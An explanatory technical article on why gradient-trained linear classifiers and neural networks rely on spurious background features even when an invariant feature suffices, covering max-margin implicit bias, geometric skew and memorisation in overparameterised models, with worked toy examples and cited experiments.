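# Why gradient-trained models use spurious features when an invariant feature would suffice: the toy models

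## The puzzle: a perfect feature is available and another is used

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a category. A training algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Those examples usually contain more than one clue to the label. In a photograph of an animal, the animal's shape is one clue, and the landscape behind it may be another if most photographs of that animal were taken in one kind of place. Ordinary training often produces classifiers that depend on the landscape, and they become less accurate when the animal appears somewhere else. Researchers have built small mathematical models to explain why this happens.

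The usual illustration involves cows and camels. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures taken at the shore. Their main experiment used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network that misclassified 19% of animal images at the sites it had trained on misclassified 41% at new sites, where the mix of species was similar. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the cow pictures into a thought experiment in which most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige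 ones as camels, but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

Shape in this example is an invariant feature (also called a "core" or "stable" feature), meaning that its relation to the label is the same in training and at test. Landscape is a spurious feature (also called a "shortcut"), meaning that it correlates with the label in training, but the correlation can vanish or reverse later. The training photographs in which the landscape agrees with the label form the majority group, and the cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word "spurious" in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, because a feature that the label causes has a genuine correlation with that label, even if the correlation is unstable. Most of the literature still uses the word loosely.

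Now suppose that shape identifies the animal correctly in every photograph, including those outside the training set. A classifier that used only landscape would misclassify the training photographs of cows on sand, while one that used only shape would make no errors. The puzzle is why training still produces a classifier that gives landscape enough weight to fail when the correlation reverses.

Real networks fail in settings close to this one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, usually the matching one. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on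 the group it handled worst. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Waterbirds is an imperfect test of the puzzle because three of its landbird species are labelled "waterbird", as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes. The birds' appearance therefore separates the classes less cleanly than the design intended, and the mislabelling affects worst-group scores.

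Making models larger has not by itself solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of its benchmarks shows urban and country cars on urban and country backgrounds, alongside objects such as a cow or a traffic light. Parameter count correlated with ordinary image-recognition accuracy (rank correlation 0.68) but hardly at all with accuracy on the worst group of cars (0.05). Models trained on larger and better-curated datasets did tend to have better worst-group accuracy. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) used 4,698 questions, written for the study, about generated images that break ordinary expectations. The best closed model answered about 60% correctly,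 compared with 96% for people. The errors include mistakes about colour, number and position, so this gap is weaker evidence about backgrounds in particular.

### What ordinary training converges to

Most of the theory starts with linear classifiers, because a feature's weight shows how much the classifier relies on it. A linear classifier computes h(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of h(x). The margin of an example is y·h(x), where y is the example's label, +1 or −1. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means a more confident prediction.

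Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example. For an example with margin m, the exponential loss is e^(−m) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both approach zero as the margin grows but never reach it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, pools all the data and minimises the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling discards useful information. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference suggests that grass is unreliable, but the pooled dataset no longer contains that difference.

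A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions can do this, some of which generalise well and some badly. Doubling any separating vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum point. The weights therefore grow forever under training, which leaves open the direction they grow in. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

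Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the direction. Define the max-margin classifier ŵ as the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_n (w·x_n) ≥ 1 for every training example n.

The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, so the smallest weight vector that gives everyone a margin of at least 1 is also the one whose boundary stays farthest from the nearest example. Their theorem covers gradient descent on the logistic loss, the exponential loss and others with the same kind of tail. From any starting point, with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

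w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the leftover ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. Divide by the length of w(t) and the leftover washes out: the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ. Nobody put a margin constraint or a penalty on the norm into the training objective.

Gradient descent favors the max-margin solution because the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the gradient. If we fold each label into its input, so that every example has label +1, each gradient step on the exponential loss is proportional to the sum of e^(−w·x_n) x_n over the examples. Each example's coefficient in this sum is its current loss. If one example has margin 10 and another has margin 20, the first has a coefficient e^10, or about 22,000, times as large. As the weights keep growing, only the examples closest to the boundary still matter, and the accumulated weight vector becomes a non-negative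 combination of them. Together with the margin constraints, this is the optimality condition for the max-margin problem.

The theorem's convergence in direction is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost every dataset the error in direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving that error takes roughly the square of the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that an adaptive method such as Adam has a different bias. If an intercept b is added as a constant input feature, the norm being minimised includes b². In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result from linear models to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that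 factor. *Position* (2026) cites their finding that margins kept growing in small image networks after the training error had reached zero.

The theorem turns the puzzle into a question about geometry, because a linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data relies on the spurious feature if and only if the max-margin classifier does.

### Two explanations that stop short

Before 2020 there were broadly two formal accounts of why classifiers use spurious features. In one, the invariant feature is only partly predictive. If shape is sometimes ambiguous, landscape adds information, and the most accurate classifier on the training distribution has to use both.

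A Gaussian example makes this exact. Let the labels be equally common, let x_inv be normally distributed around y with variance σ_inv², and let x_sp be normally distributed around y with variance σ_sp², independently once y is fixed. The log-odds of y = +1 given a single feature x with variance σ² is

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2σ² = 2x/σ²,

and the log-odds from the two features add. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the one no other can beat on this distribution, is therefore the sign of x_inv/σ_inv² + x_sp/σ_sp². Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain the same form of weight, 2μ/σ², in a many-dimensional version where the class means sit at ±μ.

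For example, with σ_inv = 1 and σ_sp = 2, the invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the optimal combination of the two features gives 87%. If x_sp then reverses at test, so that it centres on −y, the combination's accuracy drops to 75%. The classifier was still optimal for its training data, where using x_sp raised accuracy by three points.

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task on the same principle, Colored MNIST. The label marks whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but they flip it at random a quarter of the time, so no classifier using only the digit's shape can exceed 75% accuracy. They also colour each image red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than shape does, and an algorithm has to use colour to minimise training error. ERM reached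 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% at test, where the colour agreed with the label 10% of the time.

None of this applies when the invariant feature is perfect. In the Gaussian example, as σ_inv shrinks to zero, the weight on x_inv comes to dominate the weight on the other feature, and in the limit the optimal classifier is the sign of x_inv.

The other account is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to rely on features with simpler decision boundaries. Here both features typically classify the training data perfectly, so training error doesn't favor either, but the spurious one is easier to learn. For example, a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. Theorems establish this kind of bias for two-layer networks, under particular definitions of "simple". But the account applies only when the invariant feature is the more complicated one. If a linear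 boundary on the invariant feature already separates the classes, the spurious feature can't have a simpler boundary. And if the spurious feature is wrong on the minority group, it can't classify all the training data by itself.

A verbal account is also in wide use, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) states it clearly. The classifier first fits the majority group with the spurious feature. The loss on those examples then flattens, leaving little gradient for learning the invariant feature, and the classifier overfits the remaining minority examples. This seems roughly right as a description of many networks, but it does not explain why the classifier starts with the spurious feature when the invariant one fits the majority just as well and also fits the minority.

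### Tasks that ought to be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study the case that both older accounts leave out. They make the task so easy that no incidental difficulty could explain a failure. They start from a set of possible environments and define the robust classifier h* as the one with the lowest worst-case error across all of them. The invariant features are whatever h* uses, and the spurious features are the rest. They then impose five constraints and, for each, give an example of the failure that would occur without it.

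**Fully predictive invariant features.** The robust classifier makes no errors in any environment. This excludes the noisy Gaussian case above, where the best classifier on the training data uses the spurious feature.

**Identical invariant distribution.** The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. Without this condition, a classifier could fail even if it ignored the spurious feature. Suppose the true boundary is at x_inv = −0.5, but the training examples are all at 2y and 3y. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, halfway between the classes. If the test examples are at −0.5 + 0.1y, every positive example is at −0.4 and is misclassified.

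**Conditional independence** means that, once the label is fixed, the spurious feature carries no information about the invariant one. If we know a picture shows a camel, the colour of the ground tells us nothing more about the animal's shape. Without this condition, a max-margin classifier can use both features even though x_inv alone would separate the classes. For example, if x_inv + x_sp equals 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, the max-margin boundary runs parallel to the lines x_inv + x_sp = ±1 and gives both features equal weight.

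In training, the spurious feature x_sp is a single number that takes only the values +B and −B, like a background that is either green or yellow. This rules out failures caused by having many spurious features. If there were D separate spurious features, each agreeing with the label only somewhat more often than not, then for large enough D their sum would classify every training example correctly, and the max-margin classifier would use it. The weight on the spurious features relative to the invariant one would then grow at least in proportion to √D.

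With an identity mapping, the classifier receives x_inv and x_sp as separate coordinates. Suppose instead that it receives x_inv and x_inv + x_sp, with x_inv = y and x_sp equal to +0.5 or −0.5. The second coordinate always has the same sign as y, so using it increases the margin. The max-margin classifier gives the two coordinates weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which amounts to 1.2 x_inv + 0.4 x_sp. The spurious feature gets weight whether or not it correlates with the label, and a large enough shift in it at test time can flip the prediction.

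Real photographs surely violate several of these five constraints, most obviously the identity mapping. The constraints are deliberately strong so that if a model still fails when all five hold, the cause must be something more basic than the complications they remove.

Nagarajan and colleagues built a task from MNIST digits in which 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. They multiplied each image by a random matrix and set the negative results to zero, which gave a representation with enough dimensions for a linear classifier to separate the classes. They then added one coordinate, the "background", with a value of +B or −B. In training, they varied how often the background agreed with the label, from half the time to always. At test, it always disagreed. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. Neither older account predicts this, because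 the digit features are enough to separate the classes linearly, while the background is enough only when it always agrees with the label.

### Four points

Reducing the task to one invariant feature and one spurious feature makes the cause easier to see. The invariant feature is x_inv = y. The spurious feature x_sp equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, where p is at least one half and less than 1. Every training example is then one of four points, (±1, ±B), which stand for cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass. This task satisfies all five constraints as long as only the behaviour of x_sp changes at test time.

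The max-margin classifier for this dataset takes a few lines. Write w_inv and w_sp for the two weights. An example in the majority group has x_sp = yB, and its margin constraint is

w_inv + B w_sp ≥ 1.

An example in the minority group has x_sp = −yB, and its constraint is

w_inv − B w_sp ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints cancels the spurious terms and leaves w_inv ≥ 1. The squared norm w_inv² + w_sp² is therefore at least 1, with equality only when w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. These weights satisfy both constraints, so they are the solution. An intercept doesn't change the solution, because it lowers the margins of one class by as much as it raises those of the other.

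The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Any reliance on x_sp that increases the majority's margin reduces the minority's by the same amount, and w_inv would have to grow to restore it. The correlation p does not appear in the calculation because a point imposes the same margin constraint however many examples lie there.

If the training set contained no minority examples, only the first constraint would remain, and the smallest weights that satisfy it would be w_inv = 1/(1 + B²) and w_sp = B/(1 + B²). For B = 1, shape and landscape would each get a weight of one half. Adding one cow on sand to a million photographs that fit the pattern reduces the weight on landscape from one half to zero.

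In the simplest version of the cow and camel problem, gradient descent converges in direction to a solution that uses only the invariant feature. The digit classifier does not learn such a solution, although its task meets the same five constraints. Neither does the Waterbirds network, even though its training set included 56 waterbirds on land and one such example is enough in the four-point model.

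A fairly small change to the four-point dataset may be enough to make a trained classifier use the spurious feature. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which x_inv is spread evenly over an interval on each side of zero, with a gap between the classes. The weights (1, 0) still classify everything correctly. But Garg and colleagues note, citing Nagarajan and colleagues, that a linear classifier trained on a finite sample will typically give x_sp some weight. The four-point dataset puts every example at the same distance from the invariant boundary, which real data never do. The solution that ignores x_sp is also the limit of infinite training, which no real training run reaches.

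## Geometric skew: when fitting the exceptions costs less than fitting everything

Unlike the four points, real photographs lie at different distances from the boundary that separates the classes by shape. Most cows in a collection may be easy to recognise, but a few will be half hidden or seen from an odd angle, and a larger collection will contain more of these. A classifier that has to get every training example right must fit the hardest ones too.

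Nagarajan and colleagues measured the weight norm needed to fit their digit task without the background coordinate. They fitted the max-margin classifier to the digit features alone, using larger and larger training sets. Each image had 50,000 random features, more than enough to keep the classes linearly separable with up to 6,400 training images. The norm grew with the number of images. It also grew when they repeated the measurement on two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

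Each new example adds a constraint to the max-margin problem, so the smallest norm that satisfies all the constraints can't fall. In the four-point dataset, the norm stays at 1 however many examples we add, but with the digits it keeps rising, which means the nearest image gets closer to the boundary as the training set grows.

The training set consists of a majority group and a minority group. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector on the invariant features that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the smallest one that does so for the minority group alone. The minority group has far fewer examples, so if norms grow with the number of examples, ‖w_min‖ will be well below ‖w_all‖, and this gap is the geometric skew. Copying majority examples doesn't change the skew, although it does affect gradient descent that stops early.

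### Why using the background takes a smaller norm

Suppose the background x_sp is always +1 or −1. A classifier that ignores it needs a norm of ‖w_all‖. There is another way to satisfy the constraints. Give x_sp a weight of 1, and every majority example gets a margin of 1 from the background alone. Every minority example loses 1, so the invariant features have to give it a margin of 2, and the weights 2w_min do that. The squared norm of this combination is

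4‖w_min‖² + 1.

If ‖w_min‖ is 10 and ‖w_all‖ is 100, the combination has a squared norm of 401, compared with 10,000 for the classifier that uses only the invariant features. The combination classifies the ordinary photographs by landscape and learns shape only well enough to classify the few exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) makes a related comparison for classifiers that memorise the exceptions through noise dimensions.

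The argument also requires that the weights w_min put no majority example on the wrong side of the boundary. Otherwise, the background's contribution of 1 would not be enough. Nagarajan and colleagues added this requirement on the digits and on CIFAR-10 and found that it hardly changed the norm of w_min.

A dataset with two points per class shows the effect. The first coordinate is the invariant feature and the second is the spurious one. For label +1, the majority point is (1, 2) and the minority point is (5, −2). For label −1, the majority point is (−1, −2) and the minority point is (−5, 2). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the label. For a classifier that uses only that coordinate, the majority points require w_inv ≥ 1, so the solution is (1, 0), with a squared norm of 1. The minority points alone would require a weight of only 1/5.

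When the classifier can use both coordinates, the constraints are

w_inv + 2w_sp ≥ 1 and 5w_inv − 2w_sp ≥ 1.

The weights (1/3, 1/3) give every point a margin of exactly 1 and have squared norm 2/9. They equal 7/36 times (1, 2) plus 1/36 times (5, −2), which is a non-negative combination of points on the margin. This satisfies the optimality condition, so the weights are the max-margin solution.

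A new example with label +1 at (1, −2) represents a cow that is as hard to recognise as the majority cow but is standing on sand. The max-margin classifier scores it 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and misclassifies it, while the weights (1, 0) classify it correctly. If the training set had included that cow and its mirror image, the max-margin solution would have been (1, 0).

These points are a stylised finite sample. If they were the whole population, they would violate conditional independence, because you could tell from the background whether a cow was at 1 or at 5. When hard shapes are equally rare on both backgrounds, a sample can still contain one in the large majority group and none in the small minority group, as this one does.

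### The theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this comparison of norms into bounds on the spurious weight. Let r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, so that a small r means a strong skew. For any task that meets their five constraints, with B = 1, the informal version of their Theorem 1 is that the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

For the lower bound, suppose the background contributes w_sp to the margin of a majority example. The invariant features must then supply at least 1 − w_sp on that example, and more on a minority example. Meeting these margins takes a norm of at least (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖, but the max-margin classifier's norm can't exceed that of the combination described above. When the skew is strong, a w_sp near zero would require a norm above that limit, so w_sp has to be large. For the upper bound, the invariant features must give each minority example a margin of 1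 + w_sp. That takes a norm of at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖, which can't exceed ‖w_all‖.

With r = 0.01, the spurious weight w_sp lies between 0.8 and 99. With r = 0.04, it lies between 0.6 and 24. With r = 1, as in the four-point dataset, the bounds are −1 and 0, and since the full theorem limits the absolute value of w_sp, the weight must be exactly 0.

If we reverse the background of a majority example with a margin of 1, its margin falls by 2w_sp, so the classifier gets it wrong once w_sp exceeds 1/2. The lower bound guarantees such a weight only when r is below 1/16, and the upper bound rules it out only when r is above 2/3. The lower bound is uninformative when r is 1/4 or more because it is zero or negative. The upper bound is nearly useless when r is small.

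The bounds are looser than they need to be, which Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge and put down to keeping the proof simple. Their proof actually gives

w_sp ≥ 1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4‖w_all‖²)),

which is close to 1 − 2r when ‖w_all‖ is large. For r = 0.04 this raises the guarantee from 0.6 to about 0.92. The second term under the root, which the informal statement leaves out, matters when the invariant features are already cheap to use. For a general B it becomes 1/(4B²‖w_all‖²), so it also matters when the spurious feature is very small in scale and would need a large weight to have any effect. The full theorem requires, in addition, that fitting the majority group alone take at least about twice the norm of fitting the minority group.

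In the two-point example, B = 2, ‖w_all‖ = 1 and r = 1/5. The full theorem as published gives no information about this case, but the inequality in its proof implies Bw_sp ≥ 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.67.

A classifier with a large spurious weight can still make few errors, because examples far from the boundary can be classified correctly even when the background is reversed. Suppose a single invariant feature has sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the nearest majority example at 0.001 and the nearest minority example at 0.1. Then r = 0.01, and the max-margin weights are about 19.8 on the invariant feature and 0.98 on the spurious one. If every background disagrees with the label at test, the classifier misclassifies only examples whose invariant feature is smaller than about 0.05, or about 5% of them.

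The digit task is probably much worse in this respect, because many more examples lie near the boundary in high-dimensional data. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) analyses inputs passed through random features, in the limit where the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow in proportion. In that limit, the number of support vectors, the examples that determine the max-margin boundary, is proportional to the size of the training set. A weight near 1 on the background can therefore put a substantial share of the data at risk.

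### Experiments

The theorem explains why the digit classifier steadily lost accuracy as the training correlation rose, since a higher correlation shrinks the minority group and lowers r. The background values in that experiment were ±100, about a tenth of the length of the digit feature vector, so the classifier failed even though the spurious feature was not overwhelmingly large. The max-margin classifier for two classes of CIFAR-10 lost accuracy in a similar way.

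Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on non-image data, predicting a person's level of obesity from features such as height, weight and habits. They picked the training examples so that use of public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The resulting max-margin classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where transport agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it disagreed. Transport's share of the weight norm was 0.12, about 15 times its share in a classifier trained on the original data, and that second classifier got every test case right. They confirmed that the norm needed to fit the examples using the other features grew with the number of examples. This is perhaps the cleanest test of the theory, since the classifier is linear and the other features are known to be sufficient.

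Their other experiments use neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one, they drew coloured lines through the CIFAR-10 images, using one colour pattern for each of the ten classes. Half of the training images had the pattern for their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet trained on these images lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation changed at test time.

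A second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, tinted so that nearly all were bluish and only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish. The tint was uncorrelated with the label, but a ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least about 20 points when every test image was greenish. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

The tinting experiment has a hidden spurious feature, which comes from how Nagarajan and colleagues made the images. They set the red channel to zero and divided each picture between green and blue, with 95% of its intensity in one channel and 5% in the other. The sum of the two channels is the original picture whatever the tint, so it is an invariant feature. Blue minus green is a positive copy of the picture in bluish images and a negative copy in greenish ones. A linear rule that recognises cats from this difference tends to be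 right on the bluish majority and wrong on the greenish minority, which is the pattern that produces geometric skew.

That account is plausible, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue it informally, and 20 greenish images is so few that a network might do badly on them for other reasons. The norm argument is also difficult to carry over to networks. As a stand-in for the max-margin norm, they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values to fit the data. This distance grew with the size of the dataset for a fully connected network on the digits. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it levelled off under the Adam optimiser with a decaying learning rate. They attributed this to the decay, and recovered the growth by using stochastic gradient descent at a constant rate, although some of those runs ended at 99% training accuracy. A measure that depends this much on the training procedure is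 weaker evidence than the norm of a linear classifier.

### Why the norm grows

The theorem takes the ratio r as given and does not explain why r should be small. Nagarajan and colleagues say that they observed the growth of norms but did not derive it. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

An identity from Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, makes that suspicion more precise for a close relative of the max-margin classifier. The minimum-norm interpolator is the smallest-norm function whose output equals the label, +1 or −1, on every training example. When a new example arrives,

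(label − current prediction)² = s² × (increase in the squared norm),

where s is the distance from the new example's feature vector to the space spanned by the earlier ones. An example that the classifier already predicts correctly adds nothing to the norm, and a surprising example adds a lot. The norm therefore keeps growing for as long as new examples keep surprising the classifier.

The norm need not keep growing quickly. Liang and Recht study two Gaussian classes centred at distance μ from the origin, and keep the number of dimensions at ψ times the number of examples, where ψ > 1. In the limit of many examples, the squared norm is at most ψ/((ψ − 1)μ²), which is 2 when ψ = 2 and μ = 1. For data like these, the geometric skew would be modest once both groups were large, even if one were a hundred times the size of the other.

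In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out that the earlier theorem did not specify which data distributions make its lower bound positive. They explain that whether the skew appears depends on the distribution's tails. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9, so a bigger group reaches further toward the boundary. Draws from a uniform distribution can't go past its edge, and a sample of 100 already comes close to it, so a bigger group reaches little further.

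Chaudhuri and colleagues model each group as a round cloud of points. The label separates the clouds' centres along the invariant axis, and the background separates them along the spurious axis, where they lie at distance ‖ψ‖ on either side of zero (ψ here is a vector, unrelated to the ratio above). A classifier that uses the background places the minority centre closer to the boundary than the majority centre, by at most 2‖ψ‖. But the majority cloud has more points and reaches further from its centre. If its extra reach exceeds 2‖ψ‖ plus a small allowance for chance, the minority examples never touch the margin, and the max-margin classifier is the same as it would be without them. They prove that the max-margin classifier converges to this solution under that condition, and to the invariant classifier if the extra reach becomes negligible compared with 2‖ψ‖. Gaussian clouds can satisfy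 the first condition, and uniform clouds satisfy the second.

With 10,000 majority and 100 minority points per group, Gaussian majority points extend only about 1.3 standard deviations farther than minority points. The classifier therefore ignores the minority completely only if the background is a fairly weak feature, though it can still give a stronger one some weight.

This explanation has an awkward relationship to the original puzzle. Gaussian tails never end, so a Gaussian invariant feature eventually puts some examples on the wrong side of the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues keep their training sets separable by moving the classes further apart as the sample grows. Other derivations of growing norms depart from a perfect invariant feature more plainly:

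- Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, prove that the norm must grow almost exponentially with the size of the dataset for classifiers built on smooth kernels, which are in effect linear classifiers on a very large fixed set of features. The proof requires some of the labels to be noisy.
- Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, calculate the exact limiting margin for Gaussian features. It is positive only if the ratio of features to examples exceeds a threshold, so adding examples to a fixed set of features eventually drives the margin to zero and the norm to infinity. Their labels are also partly random once the features are known.

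If the invariant features separate the classes with a gap, the norm cannot exceed a fixed limit however much data is added, because one weight vector satisfies every possible constraint. The skew is then a finite-sample effect that lasts until the minority group is large enough to contain hard examples of its own, as the missing cow at (1, −2) illustrates. Garg and colleagues describe it similarly, as a failure that arises when the margin decreases with the number of samples. The required size of the minority group depends on how rare the hard examples are, and no one has derived it for digits or photographs.

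### Removing the skew

If the majority group does harm by reaching further toward the boundary, discarding majority examples should help. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by keeping a trained network's features and retraining only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88%, and on the celebrity faces it rose from 36% to 83%. The gains were about as large when they reduced the features to four dimensions, where their theory applies best. The leading Waterbirds feature did have long tails. The result supports the geometric account but can't isolate it, because balancing the groups also removes any effect of their relative sizes on the path of gradient descent.

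Nagarajan and colleagues propose keeping all the data and multiplying the minority group's margins by a constant c below 1 before maximising the smallest margin. This makes the minority harder to fit. In the two-point example, c = 1/5 gives exactly the direction (1, 0), but c = 1/10 overcorrects and makes the spurious weight negative, so c has to match the skew. The method also requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

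Whitening, which needs no such knowledge, transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ordinary max-margin objective favours directions with large variance, since a small weight there has a large effect. In simulations where the spurious feature was five times the scale of the invariant one, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. The paper also shows that whitening is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared margins while keeping each margin at 1 or more. In the two-point example, the weights (1/3, 1/3) already give every point a margin of exactly 1, so whitening leaves them unchanged and the classifier still misclassifies the cow at (1, −2).

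## Memorisation in overparameterised models

In some photographs the animal's shape may be so unclear that it suggests the wrong label. A model can't fit such an example using shape alone, but with enough parameters it can memorise the example by using details that appear in no other photograph. An overparameterised model can fit every training example, by memorisation if necessary. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang studied how this affects reliance on spurious features.

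"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) reports experiments that varied model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The training loss was reweighted so that every group counted equally. With this reweighting, the narrowest network on CelebA had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier using 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

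### A model with noise dimensions

Their linear model of this effect gives each example a label y and a background a, both +1 or −1, which agree only in the majority group. The input has three parts:

x_inv ~ N(y, σ_inv²), x_sp ~ N(a, σ_sp²), x_noise ~ N(0, (σ_noise²/N) I).

The first two are single numbers, and the third is a vector of N noise values that are independent of each other and of the label.

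Unlike in the original puzzle, the invariant feature here is imperfect. With σ_inv = 1, its sign gives the wrong label for 16% of examples, so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution also uses the spurious feature, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Reweighting removes the benefit of doing so, because the spurious feature carries no information about the label when all groups count equally. The model therefore addresses the narrower question of why reweighting stops working when N is large.

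The noise values make memorisation possible. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ_noise², and when N is large any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the output on that example and hardly affects any other. Raising one example's margin by m in this way adds m²/σ_noise² to the squared norm of the weights, which a minimum-norm classifier keeps as small as possible.

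Consider first a classifier that ignores x_inv. The proof gives x_sp a weight of 1.3125. Under the theorem's conditions x_sp is always within 0.2 of a, so every majority example gets a margin of at least 1.05 from the background. A minority example may get as little as −1.575, and the classifier memorises it by adding 2.61 through its noise vector. The squared norm is about

1.72 + 6.8 n_min/σ_noise²,

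where n_min is the number of minority examples.

A classifier that ignores x_sp has to memorise examples from both groups. With σ_inv = 1, x_inv has the wrong sign for about 16% of all n examples, and each of these needs a contribution of at least 1 from its noise vector. The squared norm is therefore at least about 0.16 n/σ_noise². On these figures, using the background requires a smaller norm whenever the minority makes up less than about one example in 43. The comparison resembles the one behind geometric skew, except that the extra norm needed to use the invariant feature now comes from examples where that feature has the wrong sign.

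Theorem 1 of the paper covers every classifier that fits the data, including those that mix the two features. Its conditions are:

- The majority makes up at least 2000/2001 of the data, and the minority has at least 100 examples.
- The invariant feature is noisy, with σ_inv² ≥ 1.
- The spurious feature is clean, with σ_sp² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
- The noise satisfies σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600², which keeps memorisation from becoming so cheap that the classifier needs neither feature.

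Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability once N is large enough. With the same imbalance but N = 0, σ_inv = 1, σ_sp = 0 and unlimited data, the classifier that minimises the reweighted logistic loss gives the background no weight, by symmetry, so its error is 16% in every group.

The large-N half of the proof works by contradiction. The max-margin classifier's norm can't exceed that of the classifier that uses the background and memorises the minority, so the max-margin classifier can memorise at most one majority example in 200. If its worst-group error were below 2/3, it couldn't rely much on the background. The noise in x_inv would then leave far more than one majority example in 200 short of the required margin, and the classifier would have to memorise them.

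An imbalance of 2000 to 1 is far more extreme than the one in Waterbirds, where the minority is about 5% of the training set, but the effect probably doesn't require such a large imbalance. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and a 10% minority, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large models. The harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size or when Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise.

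A nearly perfect invariant feature doesn't always prevent this. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) simulated a version in which the invariant feature gives the wrong sign about once in 10¹¹ examples. They scaled up the spurious feature by a factor of four and each noise feature by a factor of 20. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied mainly on the spurious feature and memorised the minority, even though the invariant feature would have sufficed. This result depends on the chosen scales.

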